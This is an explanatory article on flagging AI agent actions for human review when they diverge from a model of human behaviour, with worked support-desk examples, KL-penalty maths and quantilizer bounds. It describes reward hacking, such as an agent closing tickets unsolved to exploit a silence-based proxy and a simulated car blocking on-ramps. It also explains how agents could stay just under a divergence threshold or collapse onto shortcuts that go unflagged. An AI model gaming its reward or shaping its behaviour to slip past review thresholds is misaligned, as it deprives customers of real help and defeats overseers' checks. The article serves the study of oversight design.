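# Divergence from Human Imitation as a Trigger for Human Review of AI Agents

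## What is a divergence trigger, and what does it compare?

An AI agent is a program that takes actions on someone's behalf, such as answering customers, editing files or booking flights. The people who deploy agents usually cannot check every action, so they need a rule for choosing which ones to check. A divergence trigger is one such rule, and it compares the agent with a second model that predicts what a human would do in the same position. When the agent picks an action that the second model gives a far lower probability than the agent does, the trigger holds the action for a person to review.

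### The two policies

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action a in each situation s, usually written π(a|s). A support clerk has a policy in this sense, even though nobody could write it down. So does a language model, whose smallest actions are tokens, the word fragments it produces one at a time.

The imitation policy, written β, is a model trained to predict what a human would do next. One common way to build it is behavioral cloning, which *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) treats as supervised learning on pairs of situations and expert actions. Training adjusts the model so that its predictions match the recorded actions as closely as possible. The records can be logs left by a human operator (*Principles of Robot Autonomy*, 2026), such as a support desk's old tickets and what the staff did with them. Where no such logs exist, a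 pretrained language model can serve as β, since it has learned to continue text that people wrote. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) used the language model Mixtral this way, comparing it with an agent that played a teacher in conversation with a student. The paper also distinguishes β from the trusted policy τ, which is the actual behavior of the humans that β is trained to predict, but a divergence trigger has access only to β.

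The optimized policy, written π, is the agent's policy after training for outcomes. It often begins as an imitator of humans. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* page, the company's Go program first learned how humans play from thousands of expert games. It then trained by reinforcement learning, playing against versions of itself and learning from its mistakes.

Training for outcomes requires a score, which is nearly always a proxy reward, a measurable quantity that only approximates what the designers want. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives the example of self-driving cars that help to regulate traffic. The designers want short commutes and might reward average speed, because the two are correlated among human drivers. A similar proxy in customer support is the "assumed resolution", which SparrowDesk (2026), a vendor of support software, credits to its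 AI agent when the customer leaves without replying to the agent's last message and some further conditions hold. Customers may stop replying because they have an answer or because they have given up. A user of a different product, Intercom's Fin, objected to the same practice in a forum post, *Calculate recontact rate after (assumed) AI resolution* (2026), calling silence "not a very safe indicator" that the problem had been solved.

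Reward hacking is scoring well on the proxy reward while doing badly by the designers' real aim. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) describes it as optimization that raises the learned score while lowering the true preference, which nobody observes directly. Laidlaw and colleagues define it more precisely using a base policy, which can be an imitation policy. A score is a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward over the situations and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when optimizing that proxy yields less true reward than the base policy would have earned. The correlation may fail outside those situations and actions, which is the basic argument for monitoring how far an agent has diverged from the base policy.

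Escalation means pausing a decision and passing it to a human, who approves, changes or rejects it. Logging the decision for someone to read the next day is not escalation, because it doesn't pause the decision. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), execution stays suspended until an answer arrives, which can come from a human, a more authorized agent or an external workflow.

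### The rule and a worked example

The trigger itself takes one line. Escalate action a in situation s when

log[π(a|s) / β(a|s)] > c

where c is a threshold that the operator sets. The left-hand side is the log ratio. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat, and a threshold of 3 nats stops any action that the agent was more than about 20 times likelier to choose than the imitation policy. Equal probabilities give a log ratio of zero. If the agent has become less likely than a human to do something, the log ratio is negative and the trigger stays quiet, so an operator learns of a neglected action only through whatever the agent does in its place.

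The log ratio cannot exceed −log β(a|s), because no probability exceeds 1. At a threshold of 3, an action to which the imitation policy gives a probability above 5% cannot set off the trigger, however strongly the agent favors it. The rule therefore tests for actions that are rare among humans and no longer rare for the agent.

Suppose an AI support agent can solve a customer's case, offer a partial fix, or close the ticket unsolved. The imitation policy is learned from the staff's records, while the optimized policy is trained on a score that counts silent customers as satisfied.

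| Action | β | π | Ratio π/β | Log ratio (nats) | π × log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solve the case | 0.90 | 0.578 | 0.64 | −0.44 | −0.256 |
| Offer a partial fix | 0.09 | 0.071 | 0.79 | −0.24 | −0.017 |
| Close unsolved | 0.01 | 0.351 | 35 | 3.56 | 1.249 |

With the threshold at 3, the trigger sends closing the ticket to a person for review and lets the other two actions proceed without review. The agent chooses to close the ticket 35% of the time in this situation, so a reviewer would see about a third of such tickets.

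The last column adds up to 0.98 nats. That sum is the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler), the average log ratio over the actions that the optimized policy takes:

KL(π‖β) = Σ π(a|s) log[π(a|s) / β(a|s)]

It is much smaller than 3.56 because the agent still solves the case or offers a partial fix 65% of the time, and the log ratio is then slightly below zero.

Cohen and colleagues explain the KL divergence using an observer who sees the actions and has to guess which of the two policies produced them. The KL divergence is the evidence the observer can expect to gain when the optimized policy is acting. The log ratio is the evidence from one particular action. An observer who starts at even odds and sees the ticket closed unsolved should move to 35 to 1 in favor of the optimized policy. If the observer instead sees the case solved, the odds move to about 1.6 to 1 in favor of the other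 policy.

The KL divergence is a property of the situation, so it is 0.98 whichever action the agent picks. A KL threshold of 3 would let every ticket through, including the ones closed unsolved. A threshold of 0.9 would stop every ticket, and reviewers would spend most of their time on cases the agent had solved. Averaging can also almost completely hide a rare action. If training raised the chance of some action from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, its log ratio would be 4.6, but it would add less than 0.05 nats to the average. The average is a reasonable measure of how much an agent has changed overall, but a rule for allowing or holding back a single action needs that action's score.

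Measurements on real models suggest that large gaps are concentrated in a few places. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, compared a 32-billion-parameter language model before and after reinforcement learning, token by token, on competition mathematics problems. It measured the gap with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which, unlike KL, is symmetric and cannot exceed log 2. The two models showed almost no difference at more than 83% of positions with a training method called DAPO, and at more than 98% with a more conservative method, SimpleRL. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to review only the exceptions, although a token is much smaller than a decision to close a ticket, and flagging even 2% of tokens would mean twenty interruptions in a thousand-token answer.

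### Novelty, confidence and fixed rules

A divergence trigger measures something different from the other signals engineers already use to call in a human, though it is easy to confuse with them. It and those signals can give opposite results.

State novelty is how much the current situation differs from the training data, regardless of what the agent does next. *ThriftyDAgger* (2021), an algorithm for training robots, requests a human when the robot reaches a state so unfamiliar that it has no reference behavior to imitate, or when its confidence in finishing the task is low. For example, the support desk might receive a ticket unlike any in the logs, about a product that went on sale that morning. The obvious first step is still to ask for the order number, and both policies might give that step a probability of 0.95. Only a novelty detector would fire, because the log ratio is zero, the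 agent has no reason for doubt, and no rule forbids asking a question.

An agent's confidence is its own estimate that it is right. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) shows that an agent whose estimates are accurate should escalate when its estimated chance of being correct falls below 1 minus the cost of escalating divided by the cost of an error. If an error costs four times as much as an escalation, the cutoff is 75%. A case from *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) shows doubt without divergence. A customer with two active orders mentions canceling only one, and the agent asks a person because it cannot tell which. If the staff would have been equally unsure, both policies split evenly between the orders and the log ratio is again zero. Such mix-ups also appear often in the logs, and if the shop can reinstate a canceled order, a rule about irreversible actions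 does not apply either.

Confidence is an unreliable trigger because models often misjudge their accuracy. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found that the model overestimated its accuracy in 201 of 304 combinations of model and test condition (66%). A divergence trigger does not depend on the agent's confidence, and divergence can be large whether the model is uncertain or confident. In *Sparse but Critical*, DAPO training produced big shifts both at positions where the original model had been undecided and at positions where it had been nearly certain.

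In robotics, *EnsembleDAgger* (Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2018) separated these ideas. It let a novice controller act only if its action was close to the expert's (the discrepancy rule) and the several neural networks that made up the novice produced similar actions (the doubt rule). The networks' outputs tend to differ in states unlike their training data, so doubt is partly a measure of novelty. *EnsembleDAgger* also objected to using distance alone. A small departure from the expert's steering is harmless in open space but dangerous beside a wall, so a single threshold is too strict in one place and too lax in the other. The same objection applies to c, which doesn't measure how much harm an action could do. Other designs separate these ideas less clearly. *A Joint Imitation-Reinforcement Learning Framework for Reduced Baseline Regret* (2022), for example, adds the distance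 from a baseline action to the randomness of the agent's own policy and calls the total "divergence".

Fixed rules are the simplest signal. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends explicit confirmation before an agent sends emails, deletes files or makes purchases. Under its general formula, an agent escalates when the estimated chance of success is too low, the action is on a list of irreversible ones, or the cost exceeds a budget. No term in that formula refers to what a human would have done. Suppose a customer with a verified identity asks the support desk to delete an account. Staff do this every day, both policies give the deletion a probability of 0.97, and the agent is rightly confident, so only the fixed rule stops it.

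If the ticket in the worked example is an ordinary one, such as a forgotten password, only the divergence trigger fires. The logs hold thousands of such cases, the agent may be quite sure that closing the ticket will count as a resolution, and nobody lists closing tickets as a dangerous action. The divergence trigger fires because the staff almost never closed the ticket in such cases.

### Exploits, improvements and shared mistakes

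Training for outcomes can lead an agent to exploit flaws in how it is scored or to find a better way of doing the job. The log ratio is high in both cases, so a large gap isn't obviously a good reason to call for human review. A small gap doesn't prove the agent is safe either, because the gap is also small when the imitation policy has learned the same human mistake that the agent makes.

The best-known improvement of this kind is AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game of its 2016 victory over the Go champion Lee Sedol. Google put the chance of a human playing that move at 1 in 10,000. If AlphaGo was close to certain of the move, the log ratio was about 9.2, far above that of the ticket closed unsolved. A trigger would have stopped one of the most admired moves in the history of Go. Lee's 78th move in the fourth game, which won him that game, had the same estimate, so a low probability under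 a model of human play does not even show that the player is a machine.

The gains in the Qwen experiment also came from departures. The researchers let the original model write its answers and substituted the trained model's choices only where the two differed most. Replacing fewer than 4% of the tokens raised accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition from about 8% to about 25%.

Some departures are hard to classify even with the full record. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, from November 2025, describes a test in which the model played an airline's service agent. The airline did not allow changes to basic economy tickets, and the agent was expected to refuse. The model instead upgraded the passenger to a cabin that allowed flight changes, then changed the flights. The rules permitted both steps, but the test scored the result as a failure. The announcement praises the solution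 as creative problem solving and adds that in other contexts such a path could count as reward hacking. The model's system card, a longer technical report, describes a gap between the letter and the spirit of the instructions, and reports that the behavior disappeared once the policy stated that it was meant to rule out every route to a change. A reviewer would have needed to know what the airline meant, which the original policy did not spell out.

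## Why would training for outcomes pull an agent away from human behavior?

Reinforcement learning makes an agent more likely to repeat actions that scored well. If people rarely take the best-scoring action, training moves the agent away from human behavior. Developers often limit this shift by penalizing the agent for its distance from a reference model. When they do, a short calculation gives how far training should move the agent from the reference model on each action.

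### The penalized objective

KL-regularized reinforcement learning looks for the policy that maximizes

J(π) = Σ π(a) r(a) − λ KL(π‖β)

Here r(a) is the proxy reward for action a, and λ is the penalty per nat of divergence from the imitation policy β. The formula omits the situation s because the calculation is the same in every situation. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the standard objective for training language models on human feedback, where r comes from a reward model that predicts which of two responses people would prefer. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) traces the objective to research on optimal control in the 2000s, which others adapted to language models from 2019.

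The best policy multiplies each human probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward:

π\*(a) = β(a) exp(r(a)/λ) / Z, where Z = Σ β(a) exp(r(a)/λ)

Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see that no other policy does better, solve the formula for r(a), which gives λ log[π\*(a)/β(a)] + λ log Z, and substitute that into the objective. The terms in β cancel, leaving

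J(π) = λ log Z − λ KL(π‖π\*)

The first term is the same for every policy. KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two policies are identical, so J is highest when π = π\*. Dividing π\* by β and taking logarithms then gives the log ratio at the optimum:

log[π\*(a)/β(a)] = r(a)/λ − log Z

To illustrate this solution with the support desk's agent, suppose the proxy reward is 1 for solving the case, 1.2 for a partial fix and 5 for closing the ticket unsolved, and λ = 1.

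| Action | β | Proxy reward r | β × exp(r) | π\* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solve the case | 0.90 | 1 | 2.446 | 0.578 |
| Offer a partial fix | 0.09 | 1.2 | 0.299 | 0.071 |
| Close unsolved | 0.01 | 5 | 1.484 | 0.351 |

The fourth column adds up to Z = 4.229, whose logarithm is 1.44. Subtracting 1.44 from the three rewards gives the log ratios of −0.44, −0.24 and 3.56 in the original example.

The penalty explains why the agent does not close every ticket. Always closing would earn a reward of 5 but incur a penalty of 4.61 nats, for a net of 0.39, less than the 1.06 it would get by copying the staff. The optimal mixture earns 2.42 on average and incurs a penalty of 0.98, for a net of 1.44. The agent closes 97% of these tickets at λ = 0.5 but only 7% at λ = 2. That 7% is still seven times the staff's rate, but the log ratio is only 1.93, so a trigger set at 3 nats never fires.

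### What a large log ratio means at the optimum

At the optimum, an action exceeds the threshold c exactly when r(a) is greater than λ(c + log Z). For the support desk, that cutoff is 4.44, and only closing the ticket scores above it. Within a given situation, the divergence trigger therefore flags the actions with the highest proxy rewards. The cutoff varies between situations because it depends on Z, which is larger where the staff's usual actions already score well. An action there needs a higher score to be flagged.

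The trigger cannot distinguish deserved high scores from undeserved ones, because any proxy reward is the true reward plus an error, and the log ratio depends only on their sum. Suppose the action that staff take 1% of the time were an obscure repair that really is worth 5 to the customer. The agent would choose it 35% of the time. The log ratio would be 3.56, the same as for closing a ticket without helping anyone, although a person reading the two tickets could see the difference at once.

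It also follows that the trigger gives an operator no information about the ranking of actions beyond what the proxy reward would provide. Its advantage is that the log ratio is available before the agent acts, whereas the support desk learns only afterward whether a customer stays silent.

### Policies that miss the optimum

Real training does not reach π\* exactly. For any policy, the log ratio is r(a)/λ − log Z + log[π(a)/π\*(a)]. The last term measures the gap between the trained policy and π\* on that action. Dymetman shows that when a model can represent only some policies, maximizing J is equivalent to finding the one with the smallest KL divergence from π\*. This makes the average gap as small as the model allows, but the gap on a rare action can still be large. A trigger may therefore flag a habit that the agent picked up by accident and that does not increase its reward.

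Training for mathematics and code commonly uses right-or-wrong rewards. Dymetman shows that, as λ shrinks toward zero, the optimum under such rewards approaches the base model restricted to its correct answers. Every correct answer to a problem then has the same log ratio, equal to the negative logarithm of the base model's success rate on that problem. This is 0.69 nats for a problem the base model solves half the time and 4.6 nats for one it solves once in a hundred attempts. A trigger set at 3 nats would flag every correct answer to the harder problem, including the most conventional ones, and no correct answers to the easier problem.

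In practice, models often collapse onto a few correct answers instead. Dymetman illustrates why with an example of five possible outputs, three of them correct. When λ is small enough, the objective favors a policy that is correct 98% of the time over one that is correct 93% of the time but stays much closer to the base model's mix of correct answers. The favored answers gain probability and become more likely to set off a trigger, although they are no more correct than the neglected ones.

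Without a penalty, λ is zero and the formula for the log ratio no longer applies. The gap then depends on the course of training and when it stopped. High-scoring actions still tend to gain probability, so a large positive gap still suggests that training rewarded the action, but it no longer measures the reward.

### Departures that lower the true reward

Scoring errors may be more common among the actions that the trigger flags than among other actions. Wang and colleagues explain that strong optimization pushes a model toward outputs that were rare in its evaluator's training data. Superficial features can dominate the scores of these outputs because the evaluator had few similar examples to learn from. If the training data came from people or from a model that imitates them, β gives these rare outputs low probability.

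Laidlaw and colleagues make a related argument precise. The correlation with the true reward R, which their definition of a proxy requires to be positive, is:

ρ = average of [(r − mean of r)/σ_r] × [(R − mean of R)/σ_R]

The outer average, the means and the standard deviations σ all refer to the situations and actions that the base policy meets.

The forgotten-password ticket would fail this test on its own. Closing it unsolved has the highest score and the lowest value, so the correlation there is negative. But the definition averages over everything the staff do, so a score can correlate with customers' interests across the whole desk even if it rewards the wrong outcome on one kind of ticket.

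Their Theorem 5.1 gives a minimum for the change in true reward. Writing V_R(π) for the average true reward of a policy and V_r(π) for its average proxy reward, the theorem states:

[V_R(π) − V_R(β)] / σ_R ≥ (1/ρ) × { [V_r(π) − V_r(β)] / σ_r − √[(1 − ρ²) χ²] }

The left-hand side is the improvement in true reward over the base policy, in standard deviations. Developers can measure the first term inside the braces, which is the improvement in proxy reward on the same scale. The second term is a deduction for divergence, which is zero if the correlation is perfect and grows as the correlation weakens or the policies move apart. The factor 1/ρ converts the result from units of proxy reward into units of true reward.

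The chi-squared divergence, χ², is the ratio of the optimized policy's probability to the base policy's, averaged over what the optimized policy does, minus 1. The theorem applies it to occupancy measures, which record how often a policy visits each situation and takes each action there over its whole run. Because χ² averages the ratio itself, while the KL divergence averages its logarithm, χ² rises sharply when rare actions become common. For the single support-desk decision, χ² is 11.7, almost all of it due to closed tickets, while the KL divergence is 0.98. If the optimized policy does anything that the base policy never does, χ² is infinite and the theorem gives no assurance.

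Suppose the correlation is 0.8 and training has raised the proxy reward by 1.5 standard deviations. If χ² is 4, the deduction is 1.2 and the true reward must have risen by at least 0.375 standard deviations. If χ² is 9, the deduction is 1.8 and the minimum is −0.375, so the agent might have become worse than the people it started from, or much better. The theorem shows that a sufficiently small divergence is safe if the proxy has improved enough, but it does not show that a large one is harmful. When the divergence is large, the old evidence about the score is no longer a reliable guide, which is a reason to review the decision, though a weaker one than evidence of harm.

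In a simulation of self-driving cars, an agent trained only to maximize average speed learned to block the highway's on-ramps. Traffic already on the highway moved freely, which raised the average, while the cars behind the blockage waited indefinitely. The true reward, which was the negative of total commute time, fell from about −2,280 under the humanlike policy to −57,380. Human drivers hardly ever stop on an on-ramp and stay there, so comparing the agent with them would expose the strategy, at least if the comparison covered more than a single moment.

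Laidlaw and colleagues found that training on the proxy without a penalty left the true reward below the base policy's in all five of their test environments. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, for example, the proxy prioritized saving money on insulin, and the patients' health suffered.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) provides evidence from language-model agents by comparing two DeepSeek models that share an architecture and pretraining. DeepSeek-V3, whose later training relied mainly on imitating examples, exploited flaws in the tests in 0.6% of runs. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9%. The models' later training also differed in other ways, so reinforcement learning may not explain the whole difference.

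### How true reward changes with distance

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurement of this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgments would have been expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and called its score the gold reward. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of responses and trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels. They then optimized language models to score highly on the proxies and measured how the gold reward changed.

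The gold reward first rose with distance from the initial model and then fell, even as the proxy reward kept climbing. With d standing for the square root of the KL divergence, and a and b for constants fitted to each proxy, two formulas described the curves:

- **Best-of-n sampling** (generating n responses and keeping the one with the highest proxy reward): gold reward = d(a − b d)
- **Reinforcement learning**: gold reward = d(a − b log d)

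The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance. The researchers fitted it to data with n up to 1,000, about 6 nats from the initial model, and it correctly predicted the results at n = 60,000, about 10 nats away. Larger proxy models and more training data improved gold scores.

Two of the findings complicate choosing a threshold from such curves. Reinforcement learning required a much larger KL distance than best-of-n sampling, both to raise the gold reward and to lower it, so the researchers warned against comparing methods by KL distance. The explicit KL penalty also didn't improve the gold reward at a given distance. It acted like stopping the training early, although the researchers cautioned that this could depend on their training settings.

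*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that learn from preferences without training a separate reward model. It measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the model's response to a human-written one.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much distance a given amount of preference data can support. They treat optimization as picking the best of many responses whose true rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If K is the KL divergence, M the number of comparisons in the training data and p the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt, the average gain in true reward cannot exceed

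σ √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The limit from K comes from keeping the policy near the base policy. The limit from M exists because M comparisons cover at most 2M responses and provide no information about the others. The expected best of many draws from a bell curve grows very slowly with the number of draws. Once K exceeds the logarithmic term, moving farther from the base policy cannot raise the limit from M and may lead the policy to exploit errors in the proxy.

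Their experiments increased M from 600 to 300,000, with a 70-billion-parameter reward model supplying the labels. The best gold reward closely followed the square root of log M, both for best-of-n sampling and for π\*, which they approximated by reweighting 8,192 sampled responses to each prompt. Because of the logarithm, it takes much more data to justify a little more freedom. If p stays fixed and pM is large, multiplying the data by 500 adds only about 6.2 nats to the distance worth using.

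A model produced these labels, and Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences to future work. Their result still suggests that a fixed threshold is the wrong design, because the same departure deserves more suspicion when the agent's score rests on a few hundred judgments than when it rests on hundreds of thousands. The distances in these studies are averages over whole responses, so none can serve directly as a threshold for a single action.

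### Departures that are improvements

AlphaGo's 37th move is the standard example of a useful divergence from human play. Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, recalls that professional commentators initially thought the move was a mistake. Roughly a hundred moves later, the stone was in exactly the right place for AlphaGo to win. Google DeepMind's page quotes Lee Sedol as saying of one of the program's moves, "Surely, AlphaGo is creative." If a divergence trigger had sent move 37 to one of those commentators for approval, the alarm would have been false, and the commentator might well have rejected the move.

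The blog post *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* explains that the move's estimated value must have been very high to make up for the low probability that AlphaGo's own model of human play gave it. AlphaGo did not choose its moves by the KL-regularized formula, but the formula gives a sense of the scale. If all the other moves had equal rewards, a move with a human probability of 1 in 10,000 would need a reward 9.2λ higher than theirs to have a 50% chance of being chosen.

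In Go, the designers care about the final result itself, so AlphaGo could misjudge a position but could not win by satisfying a poor substitute for winning. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started from random play with no human games and, according to Hassabis, became arguably the strongest player in history. Its distance from human play was not a sign of trouble. The same distance could be a warning in an agent trained for a support desk that counts silent customers as satisfied, because the agent could score well without helping them.

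A more recent case is AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that Google DeepMind introduced in 2025. Hassabis says it had a "Move 37 moment" when it discovered a new way to multiply matrices, an operation that neural networks rely on. Mathematicians can check such a method by expanding the algebra, even if its steps look strange. Review works much better here than it would have for move 37, because the reviewer can verify the answer without sharing the agent's judgment or waiting a hundred moves.

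Another objection to staying close to human behavior is that an AI may be unable to solve a problem the way people do. Suppose a person and an AI can both solve a sudoku, but the AI cannot use the person's method. If the AI is trained to imitate the person's finished grids, its grids will usually contain errors because it cannot reproduce the reasoning behind them. If this imitation policy produces the correct grid once in a million attempts, an agent that always solves the puzzle by its own method has a log ratio of 13.8 nats relative to that policy.

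A KL penalty therefore discourages the agent from solving the puzzle. If every wrong grid earns nothing, the optimal policy solves it more than half the time only when the reward for success exceeds 13.8λ. Developers could lower λ enough to meet that condition, but this would also weaken the penalty on every other departure from human behavior, and nothing would make the agent solve the puzzle as a person would. Quantilizers, which limit how many times more likely an action can be than it is under the imitation policy, would keep the agent failing unless the limit was extremely loose.

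This case is odd because a proper Sudoku has only one solution, so the agent's finished grid is exactly what the person would have written. The alarm comes from the weakness of the imitation. Someone who watched the agent work might still see unhuman behavior, such as filling in and abandoning thousands of trial grids.

### The KL penalty in current training

Developers of reasoning models disagree about whether to keep the KL penalty, which penalizes a model for moving away from a reference model. Many of them use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which generates several answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) included a KL penalty in its version of GRPO, and *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) kept one.

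Others have dropped the penalty, some to encourage the departures that a divergence trigger would flag. *Learning When to Think* (2026) set it to zero because it limits the search for new reasoning strategies. The model was meant to answer quickly or stop reasoning early, which the base model rarely did. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a model for science and mathematics problems, was trained without the penalty because the project's two graphics processors could not hold both the reference model and the model in training. The DAPO method also omits the penalty, yet most token choices barely changed in the Qwen experiment.

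Results are mixed on how strong the KL penalty should be. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) found that when rewards were sparse, GRPO without the penalty collapsed, and its errors increased during training. In *PrAg-PO* (2026), a strong penalty delayed collapse but produced substantially lower accuracy than the paper's own method, which varies the prompts. *fg-expo* (2026) proposes loosening the penalty while the model is failing and tightening it as accuracy improves.

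Even a penalty that appears in the code may not work as intended. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) examines how training programs estimate KL from samples. An estimate can be right on average and still have a gradient that pushes the model in the wrong direction. The simplest estimate is the log ratio of the sampled tokens. When it is placed directly in the loss, the quantity that training minimizes, its gradient averages zero. GRPO's usual estimate does affect training, but its gradient is biased, so training does not optimize the intended objective. Subtracting the simple log ratio from the reward instead removed the bias, and the models did better both on mathematics and on science questions outside their training. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) also reports a test in which an incorrect estimate failed to enforce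 the penalty.

The reference model may also be far from human behavior. *ARMOR* (2026) resets the reference to the best model so far in its experiments on long training runs, and *Target Policy Optimization* penalizes distance from a recent copy of the model being trained. Small changes can then add up. If each of four rounds makes an action five times likelier than the round before, the log ratio for each round is only about 1.6 nats, but the final model is 625 times likelier than the original to take the action, a log ratio of about 6.4. To know how far an agent has moved from human behavior, an operator has to keep a separate imitation policy and measure the agent's distance from it.

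*ARMOR* also describes how a model can go wrong while incurring only a small KL penalty. The penalty is strong for outputs that are unlikely under the reference model, but weak for abandoning other good answers. A model can therefore collapse onto a shortcut that the reference model already used some of the time. If the support staff had closed one ticket in ten without solving it, an agent that closed every ticket that way would have a log ratio of only 2.3 nats per ticket, and a trigger set at 3 would flag none of them.

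## How much unreviewed harm does a limit on divergence allow?

A KL penalty discourages departures from human behavior, but it does not cap how much more likely a single action can become. A cap on the ratio π(a)/β(a) limits expected harm even when nobody knows which actions are harmful. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), built such a cap into an agent design called the quantilizer, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes. The same bound applies to the harm that gets past a divergence trigger.

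### The quantilizer

A quantilizer ranks actions by proxy reward, then samples from the imitation policy restricted to the top-ranked actions that make up a fraction q of its probability. With q = 1, it follows the imitation policy. As q approaches zero, it approaches choosing the action with the highest proxy reward among those the imitation policy sometimes takes.

At the support desk, closing the ticket scores highest, followed by offering a partial fix. The imitation policy takes one of these two actions 10% of the time, so a 0.1-quantilizer chooses only between them. It closes 10% of tickets and offers a partial fix on 90%. A 0.5-quantilizer chooses from the top half of the imitation policy's probability, ranked by score, which also includes some of the probability of solving the case. It closes 2% of tickets, offers a partial fix on 18% and solves 80%.

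Write Q for the quantilizer's policy. An action wholly inside the top fraction has Q(a) = β(a)/q. An action that straddles the cutoff contributes only part of its probability, so its Q(a) is smaller than β(a)/q, and an action below the cutoff has Q(a) = 0. No action therefore becomes more than 1/q times likelier. Let h(a) be the harm from an action, which is never negative, and let E_Q and E_β be averages over the actions of each policy. Then

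E_Q[h] = Σ Q(a) h(a) ≤ Σ [β(a)/q] h(a) = (1/q) E_β[h]

A 0.1-quantilizer's expected harm is at most 10 times the imitation policy's, and a 0.01-quantilizer's is at most 100 times. Nobody has to list the possible harms, as long as the imitation policy rarely causes them. MIRI gives the example of an agent that trades stocks to make money without regard for whether it crashes the market. If human traders would cause a crash once in a billion decisions, a 0.1-quantilizer would cause one at most once in a hundred million.

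An agent could not fill the top fraction with thousands of trivial variations on one dangerous action, a possibility that a reader of the blog post *Explained simply quantilizers* asked about. The fraction q is a share of the imitation policy's probability, not of the number of actions, and splitting an action into variants leaves their combined probability unchanged.

### Why no policy can promise more

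Suppose a policy makes one action t times as likely as the imitation policy does, and that action causes all the harm. If the imitation policy's expected harm is k, the other policy's is tk. Someone who does not know which actions cause harm cannot rule this out, so the best bound they can guarantee on a policy's expected harm is no lower than k times the largest ratio of its probability for an action to the imitation policy's. A guarantee of at most k/q therefore requires every such ratio to be at most 1/q.

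Of all policies that obey this limit, the quantilizer earns the highest proxy reward, because it gives the best-scoring actions as much probability as the limit allows before moving down the list. The blog post *When to use quantilization* describes the result as a frontier, where each value of q gives the most proxy reward available for the bound on harm that it guarantees.

A comment on *Explained simply quantilizers* argues that this theorem is the important part of Taylor's work, since a KL penalty also keeps an agent near a safe policy. The KL-regularized agent in the worked example makes closing a ticket 35 times as likely. A quantilizer with the same cap also closes 35% of tickets and earns a higher average proxy reward (2.53 versus 2.42), but it offers a partial fix on all the rest and never fully solves a case. The guarantee covers only the worst harm that the score could hide, so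 another policy with an equally good guarantee may serve customers better than the quantilizer.

Some ways of mixing imitation with optimization have much weaker guarantees. *When to use quantilization* considers an agent that adds a bonus for humanlike actions to the reward and always takes the action with the highest total. Because it takes that action with certainty, its ratio there is 1/β(a), which has no upper limit when actions are continuous, as steering angles are. The KL-regularized policy avoids this by spreading its probability across actions, but its ratio is exp(r/λ)/Z, so a large enough scoring error can still push it past any fixed limit.

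### From the quantilizer to a trigger

A quantilizer changes what the agent does. A divergence trigger leaves the agent's policy alone and sends every action with a ratio above 1/q to a person, which amounts to a threshold of c = log(1/q). A threshold of 3 nats corresponds to q ≈ 0.05. If A is the set of actions that the trigger lets through, then

unreviewed harm = Σ_A π(a) h(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ_A β(a) h(a) ≤ (1/q) E_β[h]

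The first step holds because π(a) ≤ β(a)/q for every action in A. The second step adds the imitation policy's harm on the reviewed actions, which cannot lower the total because harm is never negative. The proof does not depend on how π was produced, so it applies both to an agent that learned to exploit its score and to one that picked up a bad habit by accident.

To apply the bound, suppose that a partial fix does 1 unit of harm and closing the ticket unsolved does 10.

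| Action | β | π | Ratio π/β | Harm h | β × h | π × h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solve the case | 0.90 | 0.578 | 0.64 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Offer a partial fix | 0.09 | 0.071 | 0.79 | 1 | 0.09 | 0.071 |
| Close unsolved | 0.01 | 0.351 | 35 | 10 | 0.10 | 3.51 |

The imitation policy's expected harm is 0.19, so a ratio limit of 10 gives a bound of 1.9. At that limit, a person reviews every ticket the agent wants to close, and the unreviewed harm is 0.071, less than the staff would cause on their own. A limit of 50 gives a bound of 9.5, and the trigger never fires. The unreviewed harm is then 3.58, which is within the bound but about 19 times the imitation policy's expected harm.

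At the limit of 10, the actual harm is far below the bound because this agent exceeds the limit, but an agent that stayed just within it could do much more harm. The 0.1-quantilizer closes 10% of tickets and offers a partial fix on 90%, so both ratios are exactly 10 and nothing goes to review. Its expected harm is 0.9 + 1.0 = 1.9, equal to the bound. Developers who penalize escalations in training should expect this kind of policy.

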